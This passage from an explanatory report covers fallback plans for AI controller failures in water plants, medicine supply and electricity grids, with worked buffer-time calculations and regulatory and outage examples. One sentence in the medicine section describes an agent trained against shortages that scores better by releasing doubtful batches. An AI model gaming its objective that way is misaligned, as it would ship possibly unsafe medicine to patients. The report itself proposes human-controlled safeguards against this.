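The stored water lasts 6 hours at normal demand and 4 hours on a hot day, when people use one and a half times as much. With a safety margin of 1 hour, stopping passes the test only if the plant can recover in less than 5 hours at normal demand, or less than 3 hours on a hot day.

| Recovery time | Normal demand | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
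| 2 hours | Stop | Stop |
| 4 hours | Stop | The tanks run out just as the plant restarts |
| 8 hours | 2 hours without water | 4 hours without water |

The town should plan for the hot day. If it can reliably recover within 3 hours, it needs only the automatic shutdown and someone to restart the plant.

If recovery takes 8 hours, the plant should still stop on a major alarm, because the stored water gives staff several hours to arrange something better. With the margin, the town has to plan for 9 hours. At normal demand it will use 15 million litres in that time, 5 million more than it has stored.

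*Rationing* can close the gap. If everyone reduced their use immediately, a cut of one-third would be enough. But people need time to hear about the problem and respond. If the cut begins after 2 hours, it has to be 43%, because the town will already have used 3.3 million litres and the remaining 6.7 million must last 7 hours. The operator should ask people to save water as soon as a long recovery looks likely, not when the tanks are nearly empty. Large industrial users are the obvious ones to ask first.

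The town could instead run the plant slowly on a *fixed conservative dose*. Staff take over control from the AI and do a jar test, adding different amounts of coagulant to samples of the raw water to see which one clears best. They then set the feeder to that dose by hand. The highest dose is not the best, because too much coagulant can also leave the water cloudy. If the plant restarts after 2 hours, it has to run at 43% of its normal output for the other 7 hours to make up the missing 5 million litres. The slower flow puts less strain on the filters and gives the chlorine longer to act.

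This option is suitable only if the treatment equipment still works, an operator stays on site, and meters that do not depend on the AI show that turbidity and chlorine are within limits. Staff should repeat the jar test whenever the river changes. If they cannot find a dose that works, the plant must stay shut.

On a hot day, the town needs both rationing and a plant running on a fixed dose. It would use 22.5 million litres in 9 hours, leaving a gap of 12.5 million. To fill that gap in 7 hours without rationing, the plant would need to run slightly above its normal average output, which is not cautious on a fixed dose. If rationing brings use back to the normal level after 2 hours, the plant needs to run at only 57% of normal output.

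A *boil-water notice* is the last resort, for when the tanks are running out and nobody can confirm that the new water is free of germs. Sending out this water with a warning keeps the hydrants and toilets working and stops dirty groundwater from entering the pipes. Boiling kills *Cryptosporidium*, bacteria and viruses, but it does not remove most excess chemicals, so after a chemical overdose the town must tell people not to drink the water at all. Either notice has to reach people before the water does, and some will miss it. The operator and the health authority should agree in advance on the wording of each notice and the conditions for issuing it.

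The town could also build more storage. It would need another 5 million litres of usable water to cover 9 hours at normal demand, or 12.5 million to cover a hot day. For systems that do not provide water for firefighting, the Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board sets minimum storage at one average day's use, but accepts less where a plant has enough capacity and standby power. It also warns against excessive storage, because water that sits too long can lose its chlorine and grow microbes. Shortening the recovery time avoids that risk.

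### AI in water plants

AI developers have concentrated on saving chemicals and energy. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* names chemical dosing, pumping and aeration as the most effective uses of reinforcement learning in water and wastewater systems. Dosing is the riskiest of the three for drinking water, because underdosing can look like an improvement until people fall ill.

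Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta, Canada, uses an AI agent to adjust the coagulant dose at a plant that filters water through fine membranes. The agent changes the set-points within limits that the operators manage. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, a case study by the supplier, reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and that the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to 1. That is an improvement of about 92%, although the company gives it as 95%. The case study doesn't report any independent check of these results or describe what takes over if the agent fails.

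If the agent stopped sending commands, the feeder could keep dosing at its last set-point, which would be dangerous if a storm then made the river muddy. Operators can take manual control of RL Core's system, but if they adjust the dose at their old pace, the response time may return to 12 hours, twice as long as the imaginary town's storage would last. The fallback should therefore automatically adjust the dose to the flow and, where the raw water changes quickly, to its turbidity.

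The operator also should not assume that the AI has learned what to do in an emergency. According to WaterWorld, RL Core's agent learns about operators' choices indirectly, from historical data that the company loads before the agent starts, and not directly from what operators do when they take over. A well-run plant has few emergencies in its records, so the agent has few examples to learn from.

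Another system set both the coagulant dose and the mixing speed. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (2025) reports that, in on-site evaluations, the system used 33.7% less coagulant and 81.4% less energy for the slow mixing that helps particles clump. It also reports that existing methods based on past data saved at most 10% of the coagulant. The savings are large, but a regulator should want to see the quality of the filtered water during the worst storms, when a plant has the least room to cut its dose.

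Other developers leave the decision to the operator. *Reinforcement learning-based DSS for coagulant and disinfectant dosage selection* (Álvarez Díez, Pena Rois and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recommends doses of coagulant and chlorine, including doses for heavy rain and for salt water entering the source. The researchers developed and validated it in a replica of a treatment plant, then gave it to experienced staff at a real plant for comment. If such a system fails, the plant loses only its recommendations, as long as operators can still choose doses themselves.

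An operator who wants the savings can let the AI adjust the coagulant dose between a minimum and a maximum stored in a local controller. The minimum should rise automatically with the turbidity of the raw water, because a fixed minimum that suits a clear river may be much too low after a storm. The AI should have no control over the turbidity and chlorine trips, the valves they close or the restart. That way, if the AI cuts the dose too far, the plant will stop while the water in the tanks is still safe to drink.

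## Medicine supply: hold doubtful batches, keep deliveries moving

When an AI controller fails somewhere in the medicine supply, the factory should hold any batch whose quality is in doubt, because it can release the batch later but can't take back a bad medicine that patients have swallowed. Warehouses and pharmacies should keep delivering stock that has already passed its checks, because a patient who needs insulin today can't wait until next week.

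### Four functions and their defaults

| Function | Harm from a wrong action | Harm from no action | Default if the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and batch release | One bad batch reaches thousands of patients | A shortage, usually after weeks | Hold the batch until a qualified person has checked it |
| Ordering and allocation | Stock goes to the wrong places | Shelves empty over several days | Repeat recent orders and let staff adjust them |
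| Warehouse and pharmacy dispensing | A patient gets the wrong medicine | Patients miss doses within hours or days | Pick by hand, with a barcode scan or a second person as a check |
| Devices that dose a patient | An overdose or an underdose | Harm within minutes or hours | Deliver a preset rate and sound an alarm |

Only batch release should fail safe. The other three should be fail-degraded, because a slow delivery or a roughly correct dose is usually much better than none.

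A factory can hold a batch without stopping every machine. Living cells that produce a medicine will die without oxygen and a steady temperature, so local controllers have to maintain both. The factory can finish the batch and decide later whether to sell it.

The simplest fallback for ordering is to repeat the average order from the last few normal weeks. Staff should leave out any weeks in which the AI may already have been going wrong, and they will have to raise the orders themselves during an epidemic. Refrigerated stock also needs a cooling fallback, like the thermostat in the vaccine store.

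Dispensing by hand is harder if a robot has been filling the shelves. Many pharmacy robots put each box wherever it fits, so staff can't find medicines without the robot's index. A pharmacy can easily solve this by printing the list of locations every day.

### How long to hold a batch, and how many

The buffer time for a hold is how long the country's existing stock of the medicine will last. If an investigation takes 10 days, patients won't notice the hold in a country with 30 days' stock, but they will go without for 5 days in a country with only 5 days' stock. When stock is that low, the factory should test the held batch first. If the results are still unclear, the regulator and doctors have to compare the risk of using the batch with the risk of leaving patients untreated.

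The number of doubtful batches depends on how often staff check the AI. Suppose an AI inspects five batches a week, and staff compare its decisions with independent laboratory tests every three weeks. If the results disagree, up to 15 batches are in doubt, and many may have already left the factory. Weekly comparisons would limit the number to five.

### When one AI does both jobs

A company might give one AI agent control of both batch release and delivery because production plans and stock forecasts use much of the same data. If the agent fails, switching it off stops deliveries as well as releases. If the company leaves it on to protect deliveries, an agent that nobody trusts can still ship the doubtful batches.

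Holding doubtful batches also conflicts with keeping deliveries moving during normal operation. An agent trained to avoid shortages will score better by releasing a doubtful batch than by letting a shelf run empty.

The company should record whether each batch is "held" or "released" in a conventional database that the AI can read but not change. The warehouse system should block any batch marked "held", even if the AI orders it to ship. If each job has its own off-switch, staff can stop releases while deliveries continue.

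The ordering system must also account for held batches. It will order too little if it counts them as available, but if it ignores them, it may reorder the whole amount and leave the company with far too much stock once the hold ends.

### What the European rules require

Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), companies should make sure that critical processes can continue when a computer system breaks down, for example with "a manual or alternative system". The time needed to bring in the alternative should depend on the risk, and they should document and test the arrangements. The annex sets no maximum time, so each company has to work out its own.

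Under a separate clause, a computer system that records the release of batches should allow only Qualified Persons, the professionals who certify batches in the EU, to certify the release. A Qualified Person therefore has to sign, though an AI may gather the evidence for the decision.

An older version of the annex, archived as the Government of Canada's *PIC/S Annex 11*, linked the switching time to urgency and gave the example that information needed for a recall must be available at short notice. A company that loses its AI may need to find batches that have already left the factory, so it should keep its delivery records where staff can read them without the AI.

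The 2025 draft revision of *Annex 11* has no separate business-continuity clause. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates, is revising the annex with EU inspectors. The draft requires a tested disaster recovery plan that, where applicable, keeps operations going within a defined recovery time, but it no longer explicitly mentions a manual or alternative system. That omission would be a loss for companies that use AI, because a plan to restore a failed system is useless if the supplier has permanently withdrawn it. The draft also requires contracts with service providers to include an exit strategy, but only for keeping control of the data.

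Another 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, contains the rules for AI itself. It covers machine-learning models in "critical" manufacturing uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

| Kind of model | Critical uses under the draft |
|---|---|
| Static (it stops learning before use) and deterministic (identical inputs always give identical outputs) | Allowed, after testing |
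| Keeps learning during use | Should not be used |
| May give different outputs for identical inputs | Should not be used |
| Generative AI, including large language models | Should not be used |

A camera system that accepts or rejects vials could therefore qualify, but a language-model agent making the same decision could not. Companies may use generative AI for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that its outputs are suitable.

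A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company needs to measure its human inspectors' performance before it installs the AI. The company should consider having the model mark an item "undecided" when the model's confidence is very low. The model is then fail-silent for that item, and a person can decide.

Somebody has to be available to make those decisions. Suppose a line inspects 10,000 vials an hour and the model marks 1% of them, or 100 an hour, undecided. An inspector who spends 20 seconds on each can handle 180 an hour. If a lamp fades and the undecided share rises to 5%, or 500 an hour, the factory has to slow the line to 3,600 vials an hour or find more inspectors.

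Human review can also miss errors that are visible only across many decisions. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A later review found that one site's problems were always rated medium or low, although some should have been high. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave low scores to reports that lacked words such as "sterile". This is one adviser's account of one unnamed company, but the mistake is easy to repeat elsewhere. Limiting companies to static, deterministic models would not prevent it, since such a model can make the same mistake every time.

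Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026 and had drawn about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Its exclusion of language models may not survive. ISPE, an industry body for pharmaceutical engineering, argued that companies should be free to use generative and continuously learning models in critical work if they evaluate them rigorously. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the exclusion and held a workshop in the summer of 2026 on what safeguards might be enough. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. Until a revised text takes effect, the 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies, according to the software company Scilife.

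Since 16 July 2026, makers of veterinary medicines have had to follow stricter, directly binding good manufacturing practice (GMP) regulations, which include an annex on computerised systems, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

Annex 22 would apply only to manufacturing, so it would not cover an AI that decides which hospital gets the last 1,000 packs of an antibiotic, even though that AI could do just as much harm. Health services that buy such a system should write their own fallback requirements into the contract.

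### Insulin pumps that fall back to a preset rate

An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm that calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump that delivers it. Most of these algorithms use conventional control mathematics rather than machine learning, but an AI would need the same kind of fallback.

Stopping the pump is safe only for a short time. Pumps use fast-acting insulin, so the body has no long-acting supply when the pump stops. For someone with type 1 diabetes, ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, can begin within hours.

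If the algorithm or the sensor fails, the pump therefore usually returns to a *basal rate*, a steady background dose that the user and their doctor programmed in advance. The Omnipod 5 has a more cautious fallback. After about 20 minutes without sensor readings, it delivers either the programmed rate or the rate its algorithm had recently been using, whichever is lower. The user then has to check their glucose with a finger prick and decide on any extra insulin for meals.

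Even the preset rate can be unsafe if the algorithm has already given too much insulin. Suppose a person's glucose is 7 millimoles per litre, but a faulty sensor reads 12. The algorithm delivers 2 extra units to bring it down, and for this person each unit lowers glucose by 2.5. Their glucose could fall to

7 − 2 × 2.5 = 2,

which is dangerously low. If the pump now detects the fault and returns to its preset rate, the 2 extra units are still in the body. The person needs sugar, and the pump should pause. A pump without a working sensor can't tell that this has happened, so the alarm has to tell the user to measure their glucose at once.

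The preset rate may also be wrong because it is years old or because the user is exercising hard, and it depends on a working pump. In 2024, a faulty version of an iPhone app for Tandem's insulin pumps kept crashing and restarting. The repeated wireless connections drained the pumps' batteries, and some pumps shut down early. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths by mid-April. The app was only an accessory, but it drained the battery that the pump needs to deliver the preset rate. People who use a pump therefore need insulin and a pen or syringe within reach.

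### What manual work achieved in real outages

Three attacks on American health companies give some idea of how well medicine and blood can be supplied without the usual software. Criminals disabled ordinary computer systems, not AI, but staff had the same immediate problem they would have after losing an AI. They had to keep supplies moving by other means.

OneBlood supplies blood to more than 250 hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Ransomware disabled its software on 29 July 2024, and staff began to label blood by hand. OneBlood said manual processes took "significantly longer" and affected how much blood was available, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack on major US blood center prompts hundreds of hospitals*. OneBlood still had plenty of blood in stock. Staff had so much to label that shipments fell badly behind, according to a joint bulletin by the American Hospital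 Association and Health-ISAC (2024), a security network for the health sector.

A patient can die from blood of the wrong group, so labelling is a release check as well as a step in delivery. OneBlood was right to accept the delay rather than send out unlabelled units. Hospitals had to make their existing stock last, and *Hospital blood supplier back online following ransomware attack* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that some delayed surgery or used other suppliers.

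On 4 August, OneBlood said its main software had passed its checks and was running at reduced capacity, but labelling by hand continued, according to *Blood center restoring IT after cyberattack that affected hospitals* in Becker's Hospital Review. Output was back to normal on 8 August, ten days after the attack.

Other blood centres filled much of the gap. *An interorganizational task force for disasters affecting US blood supply* reports that 20 of them sent about 3,700 units of red cells and 1,400 of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Losing the software strained the supply more than the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, one of the country's worst, when treating the victims took 499 blood components in 24 hours and local centres managed without the task force.

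New York Blood Center Enterprises suffered a similar attack in January 2025, days after it declared an emergency because donations were low. The task force again arranged shipments from other suppliers. It estimated that each of the two attacks caused 9 to 11 days of disruption.

The cyberattack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 disrupted payments more than medicine stocks. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, passed insurance claims between pharmacies and insurers across the United States. When it went offline, pharmacies still had medicines on their shelves, but many couldn't check what a patient's insurance would pay. Some patients had to pay the full price or wait.

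Little more than a week after the attack, UnitedHealth said that over 90% of the country's roughly 70,000 pharmacies had changed how they sent electronic claims, and that the rest had offline methods. It restored most of its own pharmacy services in about two weeks. These are the company's figures, and they count pharmacies rather than prescriptions. But in an American Hospital Association survey that March, 74% of the hospitals that replied said the attack had directly affected patient care.

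Pharmacies that used Change Healthcare recovered quickly because most could switch to another electronic route, while OneBlood's staff had to do by hand what software normally did. An operator who relies on an AI for orders or claims should look for a second electronic route before planning to use paper. If only the payment system fails, a pharmacy should dispense urgent medicines and settle the bill later.

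An AI failure might be easier to deal with than these attacks in one respect, because the databases and label printers would probably still work. But ransomware is obvious at once, whereas a faulty AI could send stock to the wrong hospitals for weeks before anybody noticed. Staff would then have to correct the records as well as replace the controller. Outside help may also be harder to find, because the 20 centres that helped OneBlood had working systems, and they might not have if they and OneBlood had all relied on the same AI supplier.

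### How long the stock lasts

Let S be the stock, measured in days of normal demand, and let r be the share of demand that the fallback can still deliver. Each day, the fallback supplies r and the stock supplies the remaining 1 − r, so the stock lasts

S / (1 − r) days.

With ten days of stock and a fallback that delivers 40% of demand, that is 10/0.6, or about 17 days.

| Share the fallback delivers | How long ten days of stock lasts |
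|---|---|
| 0% | 10 days |
| 40% | 17 days |
| 70% | 33 days |
| 90% | 100 days |

By the same formula, a hospital with S days of stock can get through an outage of T days only if the fallback delivers at least 1 − S/T of demand. With three days of stock, it would need 70% of its normal deliveries to last through a ten-day outage like OneBlood's. The only way to find out whether the fallback can deliver that much is to run it for a day or two and count the deliveries.

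The formula assumes that the fallback starts at once and that demand stays normal. If staff need two days to set up the fallback, the stock in the first example lasts 15 days instead of 17. Hoarding has a much larger effect. If it raises demand by half and the fallback still delivers only 40% of the normal amount, ten days of stock lasts 10/(1.5 − 0.4), or about 9 days, even if the fallback starts immediately.

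The fallback can raise demand for particular items. After a cyberattack in June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for several London hospitals, staff could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual. They used more type O, which is safe for most people, and the health service had to appeal for type O donors. Total demand for blood might have looked normal while demand for type O rose.

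### Why an average is misleading

A warehouse with an average of ten days' stock may have 30 days of one medicine and none of another. Medicines that spoil quickly are a particular problem because nobody can stockpile them.

Platelets usually keep for only five to seven days, and testing and processing take up one or two days, according to *Designing a Resilient–Sustainable Supply Chain Network of Age-Differentiated Blood Platelets*. A hospital that receives platelets with three days left can't usefully hold more than three days' supply. If 40% of deliveries still arrive, that supply lasts at most five days, about half as long as the OneBlood outage.

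In this invented example, a hospital warehouse loses its ordering AI for 14 days. Staff can process 40% of the usual orders by hand. The warehouse supplies four medicines in equal amounts, and each order takes the same time to process.

| Medicine | Days of stock | How long it lasts if staff process 40% of every order | Share of orders it needs to last 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure tablets | 16 | 27 days | 0% |
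| Antibiotic injection | 10 | 17 days | 29% |
| Short-lived infusion | 3 | 5 days | 79% |
| Cancer medicine from a single factory | 11 | 18 days | 21% |
| **Average** | **10** | **17 days, from the average stock** | **32%** |

If staff divide their time equally, the infusion runs out after 5 days, even though the warehouse appears safe for 17 days based on the average. If they ignore the tablets and spend most of their time on the infusion, all four medicines last the full 14 days. This takes 32% of the usual work, so staff have some time to spare.

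Staff should therefore start the ranking by identifying which medicines will run out before the AI is back. They can ignore the rest for now. If they still can't cover all of those medicines, they have to rank them by how badly and how soon patients would suffer without them, and by whether doctors could prescribe something else.

Suppose the warehouse can process only 20% of its usual orders. That is just enough to keep the infusion in stock for 14 days, but the antibiotic will then run out on day 10 and the cancer medicine on day 11. Or staff can keep the other two in stock and let the infusion run out on day 4. If the infusion keeps premature babies alive and the antibiotic has a good substitute, the infusion should come first, and the hospital should start looking for more of the cancer medicine on day 1.

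Extra staff can't help if the factory has nothing to send. Doctors then have to reserve the remaining stock for the patients who need it most. The hospital's doctors and pharmacists should agree before an outage on which patients come first, and keep that ranking and the latest stock count on paper.

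## Electricity grids: no safe stop for the whole system

A generator or a power line can disconnect safely when something goes wrong, but the whole grid has no safe stop. It should keep running through the loss of any single part, and if it loses more than that, cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. Some of the controls that make this possible act too fast for a person to take over, so they must keep working at each site even when the AI is unavailable.

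### Why a generator can stop and the grid cannot

When a fault threatens a generator, a *protective relay*, which automatically monitors electrical readings, opens a circuit breaker. The steam or fuel valves close and the machine stops. When a tree touches a power line, breakers open at both ends and the line loses power. Both shutdowns are fail-safe, and customers usually notice nothing because operators follow the *N − 1 rule*, under which a grid with N parts must still work after losing any one of them.

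The rule works only because the other parts keep running. If they all stopped, hospitals, water pumps and phone networks would have to run on their own batteries and generators. Unlike a waterworks with full tanks, a grid stores very little energy that it can release without a working control system, and much of that is in its spinning generators.

### How fast the frequency falls

Grids run on alternating current, at 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Large generators spin in step with this frequency. If customers use more power than the generators produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Their resistance to this change is called *inertia*. The *inertia constant*, H, is the number of seconds for which a machine could supply its full rated output from its rotation alone.

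Take a 50 Hz system whose generators have a total rating, S, of 30 gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit close to the gigawatt (GW), and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. The rotating energy is H × S, or 120 gigawatt-seconds. If a power station producing 1 GW suddenly disconnects, the frequency, f, at first changes at

df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2HS) = −(50 × 1) / (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ −0.21 Hz per second,

where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost power. The 2 is there because rotating energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

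Without any response, the frequency would fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in about 5 seconds. At 49 Hz, grids in continental Europe start to disconnect customers automatically. After roughly 12 seconds, this system would reach about 47.5 Hz, where generators may disconnect to avoid damage, and the grid collapses.

| Case | Initial fall per second | Time to fall 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.21 Hz | 4.8 seconds |
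| Half the inertia | 0.42 Hz | 2.4 seconds |
| Twice the lost power | 0.42 Hz | 2.4 seconds |
| Both | 0.83 Hz | 1.2 seconds |

Suppose the remaining generators raise their output steadily and have replaced all of the lost 1 GW after T seconds. The frequency then falls by about 0.21 × T/2 Hz. To keep it above 49 Hz, the generators must finish within 9.6 seconds. An operator could not read the alarm, work out what had happened and telephone a power station in that time.

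By the same figures, a complete stop fails the buffer-time test badly. If customers were using 25 GW and every generator lost its steam or fuel at once, the rotating machines could supply them for only about 0.2 seconds before the frequency fell by 1 Hz. Recovery takes hours. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody has fully tested Spain's restoration process.

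### Which layers a person can back up

Grid control works in layers, and each one gives the next, slower layer time to act.

| Layer | Time to act | What happens if its AI disappears | What should take over | Can a person do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Immediate | Running machines still resist the change | A minimum level of inertia that the AI cannot lower | No |
| Governor response | Seconds | Generators under the AI's direct control stop responding to frequency | A local governor with its own settings | No |
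| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Generators hold their last targets and the frequency drifts | A conventional program, then operators | Yes, for a while |
| Dispatch and security studies | Minutes to half an hour | The plan goes out of date and new risks stay hidden | The last plan, preset limits and conventional software | Yes, at higher cost |

Inertia needs no controller, so an AI failure cannot switch it off. But an AI that decides which power stations run can leave the grid with too little of it. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronic converters called *inverters*, which add no inertia unless their software imitates it. If engineers want the frequency to fall no faster than 0.5 Hz a second after losing 1 GW, the grid needs at least

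50 × 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 50 gigawatt-seconds

of rotating energy. A conventional program should reject any AI schedule that falls below this minimum. Even at the minimum, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in 2 seconds without a response, so batteries or other fast equipment would have to act very quickly.

A *governor* is a device at each generator that opens the steam or fuel valve further as the machine slows. Its *droop* setting determines how strongly it responds. With a droop of 5%, a generator would raise its output by its full rating if the frequency fell by 5%, which is 2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. Generators with a combined rating of 12.5 GW would therefore add 5 GW for each hertz the frequency fell. If they had enough spare capacity, they would replace the lost 1 GW, and the frequency would settle at 49.8 Hz.

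An AI can choose the droop settings or decide which generators hold spare capacity, but the governor itself should measure the frequency on site and respond even if every data link is down. Batteries that do the same job need the same kind of local rule, and so do protective relays, which often have to act within about a tenth of a second.

*Automatic generation control* (AGC) then brings the frequency back to 50 Hz over several minutes by sending new targets to many power stations. If an AI running AGC stops sending targets, the generators hold their last ones. Suppose demand rises by 1 GW over a morning hour. After 15 minutes the system is 250 megawatts (MW) short, and the governors hold the frequency at about 49.95 Hz. After an hour the frequency is down to 49.8 Hz, and the governors have used up the capacity reserved for a breakdown. Operators have time to telephone power stations, but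 a conventional AGC program should take over first.

A wrong command from the AI is more dangerous to the grid than no command. An AI that lowered every output target by 5% in a system supplying 25 GW would create a shortage of 1.25 GW, which is worse than losing the power station in the example. The conventional program should therefore limit how much the AI can change total output in a minute.

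*Dispatch* sets how much each power station should produce, often every five minutes, to minimize cost. *Security studies* check whether the grid could withstand the next failure. A program called a state estimator combines measurements with a model of the network to estimate the grid's present condition. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time. North American rules require operators to assess the grid this way at least every 30 minutes.

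If a dispatch AI fails, the grid becomes more expensive to run before anyone loses power, because the last plan stays roughly right for a while and engineers can run an older program. Losing the security studies has no immediate effect, but operators no longer know whether one more failure would overload a line. They can ask a neighbouring control centre for its results, or reduce the flow on important lines to limits that engineers calculated beforehand.

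People can therefore back up AGC, dispatch and security studies if they still have working displays and telephones, but they cannot back up governors, relays or inertia. If an AI performs any of these last three functions, its backup has to be another automatic device at the same site.

### What happened when control rooms lost their software

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, collects reports of failures in energy management systems (EMS), the control-room software that operators use to watch and control the grid. Its reference document on these failures analysed 521 events between October 2013 and April 2019. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) examined 220 events, some from the same period.

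| What failed | Events, 2018–2020 | What operators lost |
|---|---|---|
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 103 | A forecast of what the next failure would do |
| SCADA, the main monitoring and control system | 77 | The ability to see equipment and switch it remotely |
| Remote terminal units | 25 | Data from, and control of, particular sites |
| Links between control centres | 13 | Data from neighbouring grids |
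| Automatic generation control | 2 | Central adjustment of generators |

None of these failures led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply, and the median failure lasted about an hour in each of the three years. This is good evidence that a grid can run for an hour without some of its central software, as long as the local controls work and nothing else goes wrong.

This is weaker evidence about AI, because a failed display sends no bad commands. The reporting was also voluntary and covered only failures of 30 minutes or more. Reports fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, partly because many companies stopped reporting partial failures after a rule change in April 2019.

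NERC classified the causes of 203 events. The largest group, 67 events, came from problems with management and organisation, including poor planning of changes and too little checking of other people's work. Sixteen failures among transmission companies followed a loss of power supply, even though the sites had backup power. Both AGC failures came from bugs introduced by routine software updates, which suggests a risk for AI products that suppliers update often.

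Some backups were less independent than they looked. NERC warns that data links from different telecom companies may pass through the same hub. Badly configured alarms at some Canadian control centres also kept operators from noticing promptly that their studies had stopped working, which lengthened the recovery.

A median outage of an hour is tolerable only if operators know about it. On 14 August 2003, alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour. During that time, several of its lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators did not see how weak the grid had become, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

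### The two-hour limit for a backup control centre

NERC (2017) submitted EOP-008-2, the second revision of its standard for losing a control centre, to US federal regulators for approval. The standard gives operators at most two hours to get the backup fully working after losing the main centre's functions. Each year they must test switching to the backup and then run on it for at least two continuous hours.

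Two hours is a usable upper limit for an AI that handles dispatch, though the morning example shows that operators need some way to adjust generators much sooner. It is about 750 times too long for a governor, so the standard relies on local equipment to keep the grid stable while staff drive to another building.

The standard also requires that the main and backup centres not depend on each other. A cloud AI serving both centres could undermine this independence without violating the standard's wording. The backup centre should be able to run without the AI, and the annual test should include a period with the AI switched off.

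NERC has also recommended drills for restoring the grid when these tools are unavailable. NERC's *RSTC Agenda September 11 2024* (2024) shows that an updated edition of its reference document was up for approval in autumn 2024, so operators should look for the newer advice.

### When small protective stops add up

It is reasonable for a single generator to disconnect when voltage or frequency looks abnormal, but dangerous for thousands to disconnect at the same moment because they follow the same rule. This is a common-cause failure in which every device works as intended.

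The 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, the American standard for small generators such as rooftop solar panels, required small units to disconnect within 0.16 seconds if the frequency fell below 59.3 Hz. The rule made sense when such units were rare. It protected equipment and helped prevent panels from keeping a line live while repair crews thought it was dead. But as solar power grew, a moderate drop in frequency could have disconnected a large amount of generation and become severe.

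An amendment in 2014 allowed wider settings, and the 2018 edition requires units to *ride through* disturbances. They must be able to stay connected for almost five minutes at frequencies as low as 57 Hz. They must also be able to help regulate voltage, which the 2003 edition had forbidden. To protect repair crews, a unit must still stop if its part of the network is cut off from the rest. Many older inverters still have the old settings.

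Large solar farms have had similar trouble. *Large disturbance events involving unexpected behavior from IBRs*, a list from ESIG, an association of grid specialists, includes a 2016 fault that interrupted 1,200 MW of solar power in California. Many of the inverters had misread the frequency during a very brief disturbance. The list also includes an event in Britain on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a transmission line. Relays cleared the fault in less than 0.1 seconds. The expected loss was about 150 MW of small generators, but the grid also lost much of the Hornsea offshore wind farm and part of a gas power station.

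The total loss of generation in Britain grew to nearly 1.9 GW, while the grid was holding reserves for a loss of about 1 GW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers. This kept the rest of the system running, and those customers had power again within about 45 minutes. The grid was fail-degraded, which was the right result once it had lost more than one large source. Some commuter trains were stranded for much longer because their software had shut them down in response to the low frequency, and some needed a technician to restart them.

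#### The Virginia data centres

Customers can cause the same problem by disconnecting. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another brief drop in voltage, making six in 82 seconds.

Data centres nearby have batteries and diesel generators to protect their computers. According to NERC's incident review of January 2025, some of their systems counted voltage drops and, after three within a minute, switched the building to its own power until somebody switched it back. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid almost at once.

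The computers stayed on, so the data centres were fail-operational from their owners' point of view, but the grid suddenly had too much power. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz because the eastern North American grid is enormous. In the 30 GVA example, losing 1,500 MW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.31 Hz in the first second. Voltage also rose on the eastern grid, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it.

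No customer lost power on that occasion, but data centres are growing fast and many use similar protection. Grid operators need to know a data centre's protection settings before they connect it. They should also require data centres to return to the grid gradually, because 1,500 MW of demand coming back at once would be as difficult to handle as losing a large power station.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power

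The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how quickly protective stops can bring down an entire grid. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel of 49 experts found no single root cause and did not list AI as a factor.

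Grid voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants had to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. A hypothetical plant producing 100 MW might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If its output fell to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10, even if the voltage was already too high.

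That morning, operators in Spain and France had been dealing with oscillations, regular swings in power flow and frequency across the grid. They cut exports and reconnected lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) explains that this calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. Then events moved too fast for anyone to intervene:

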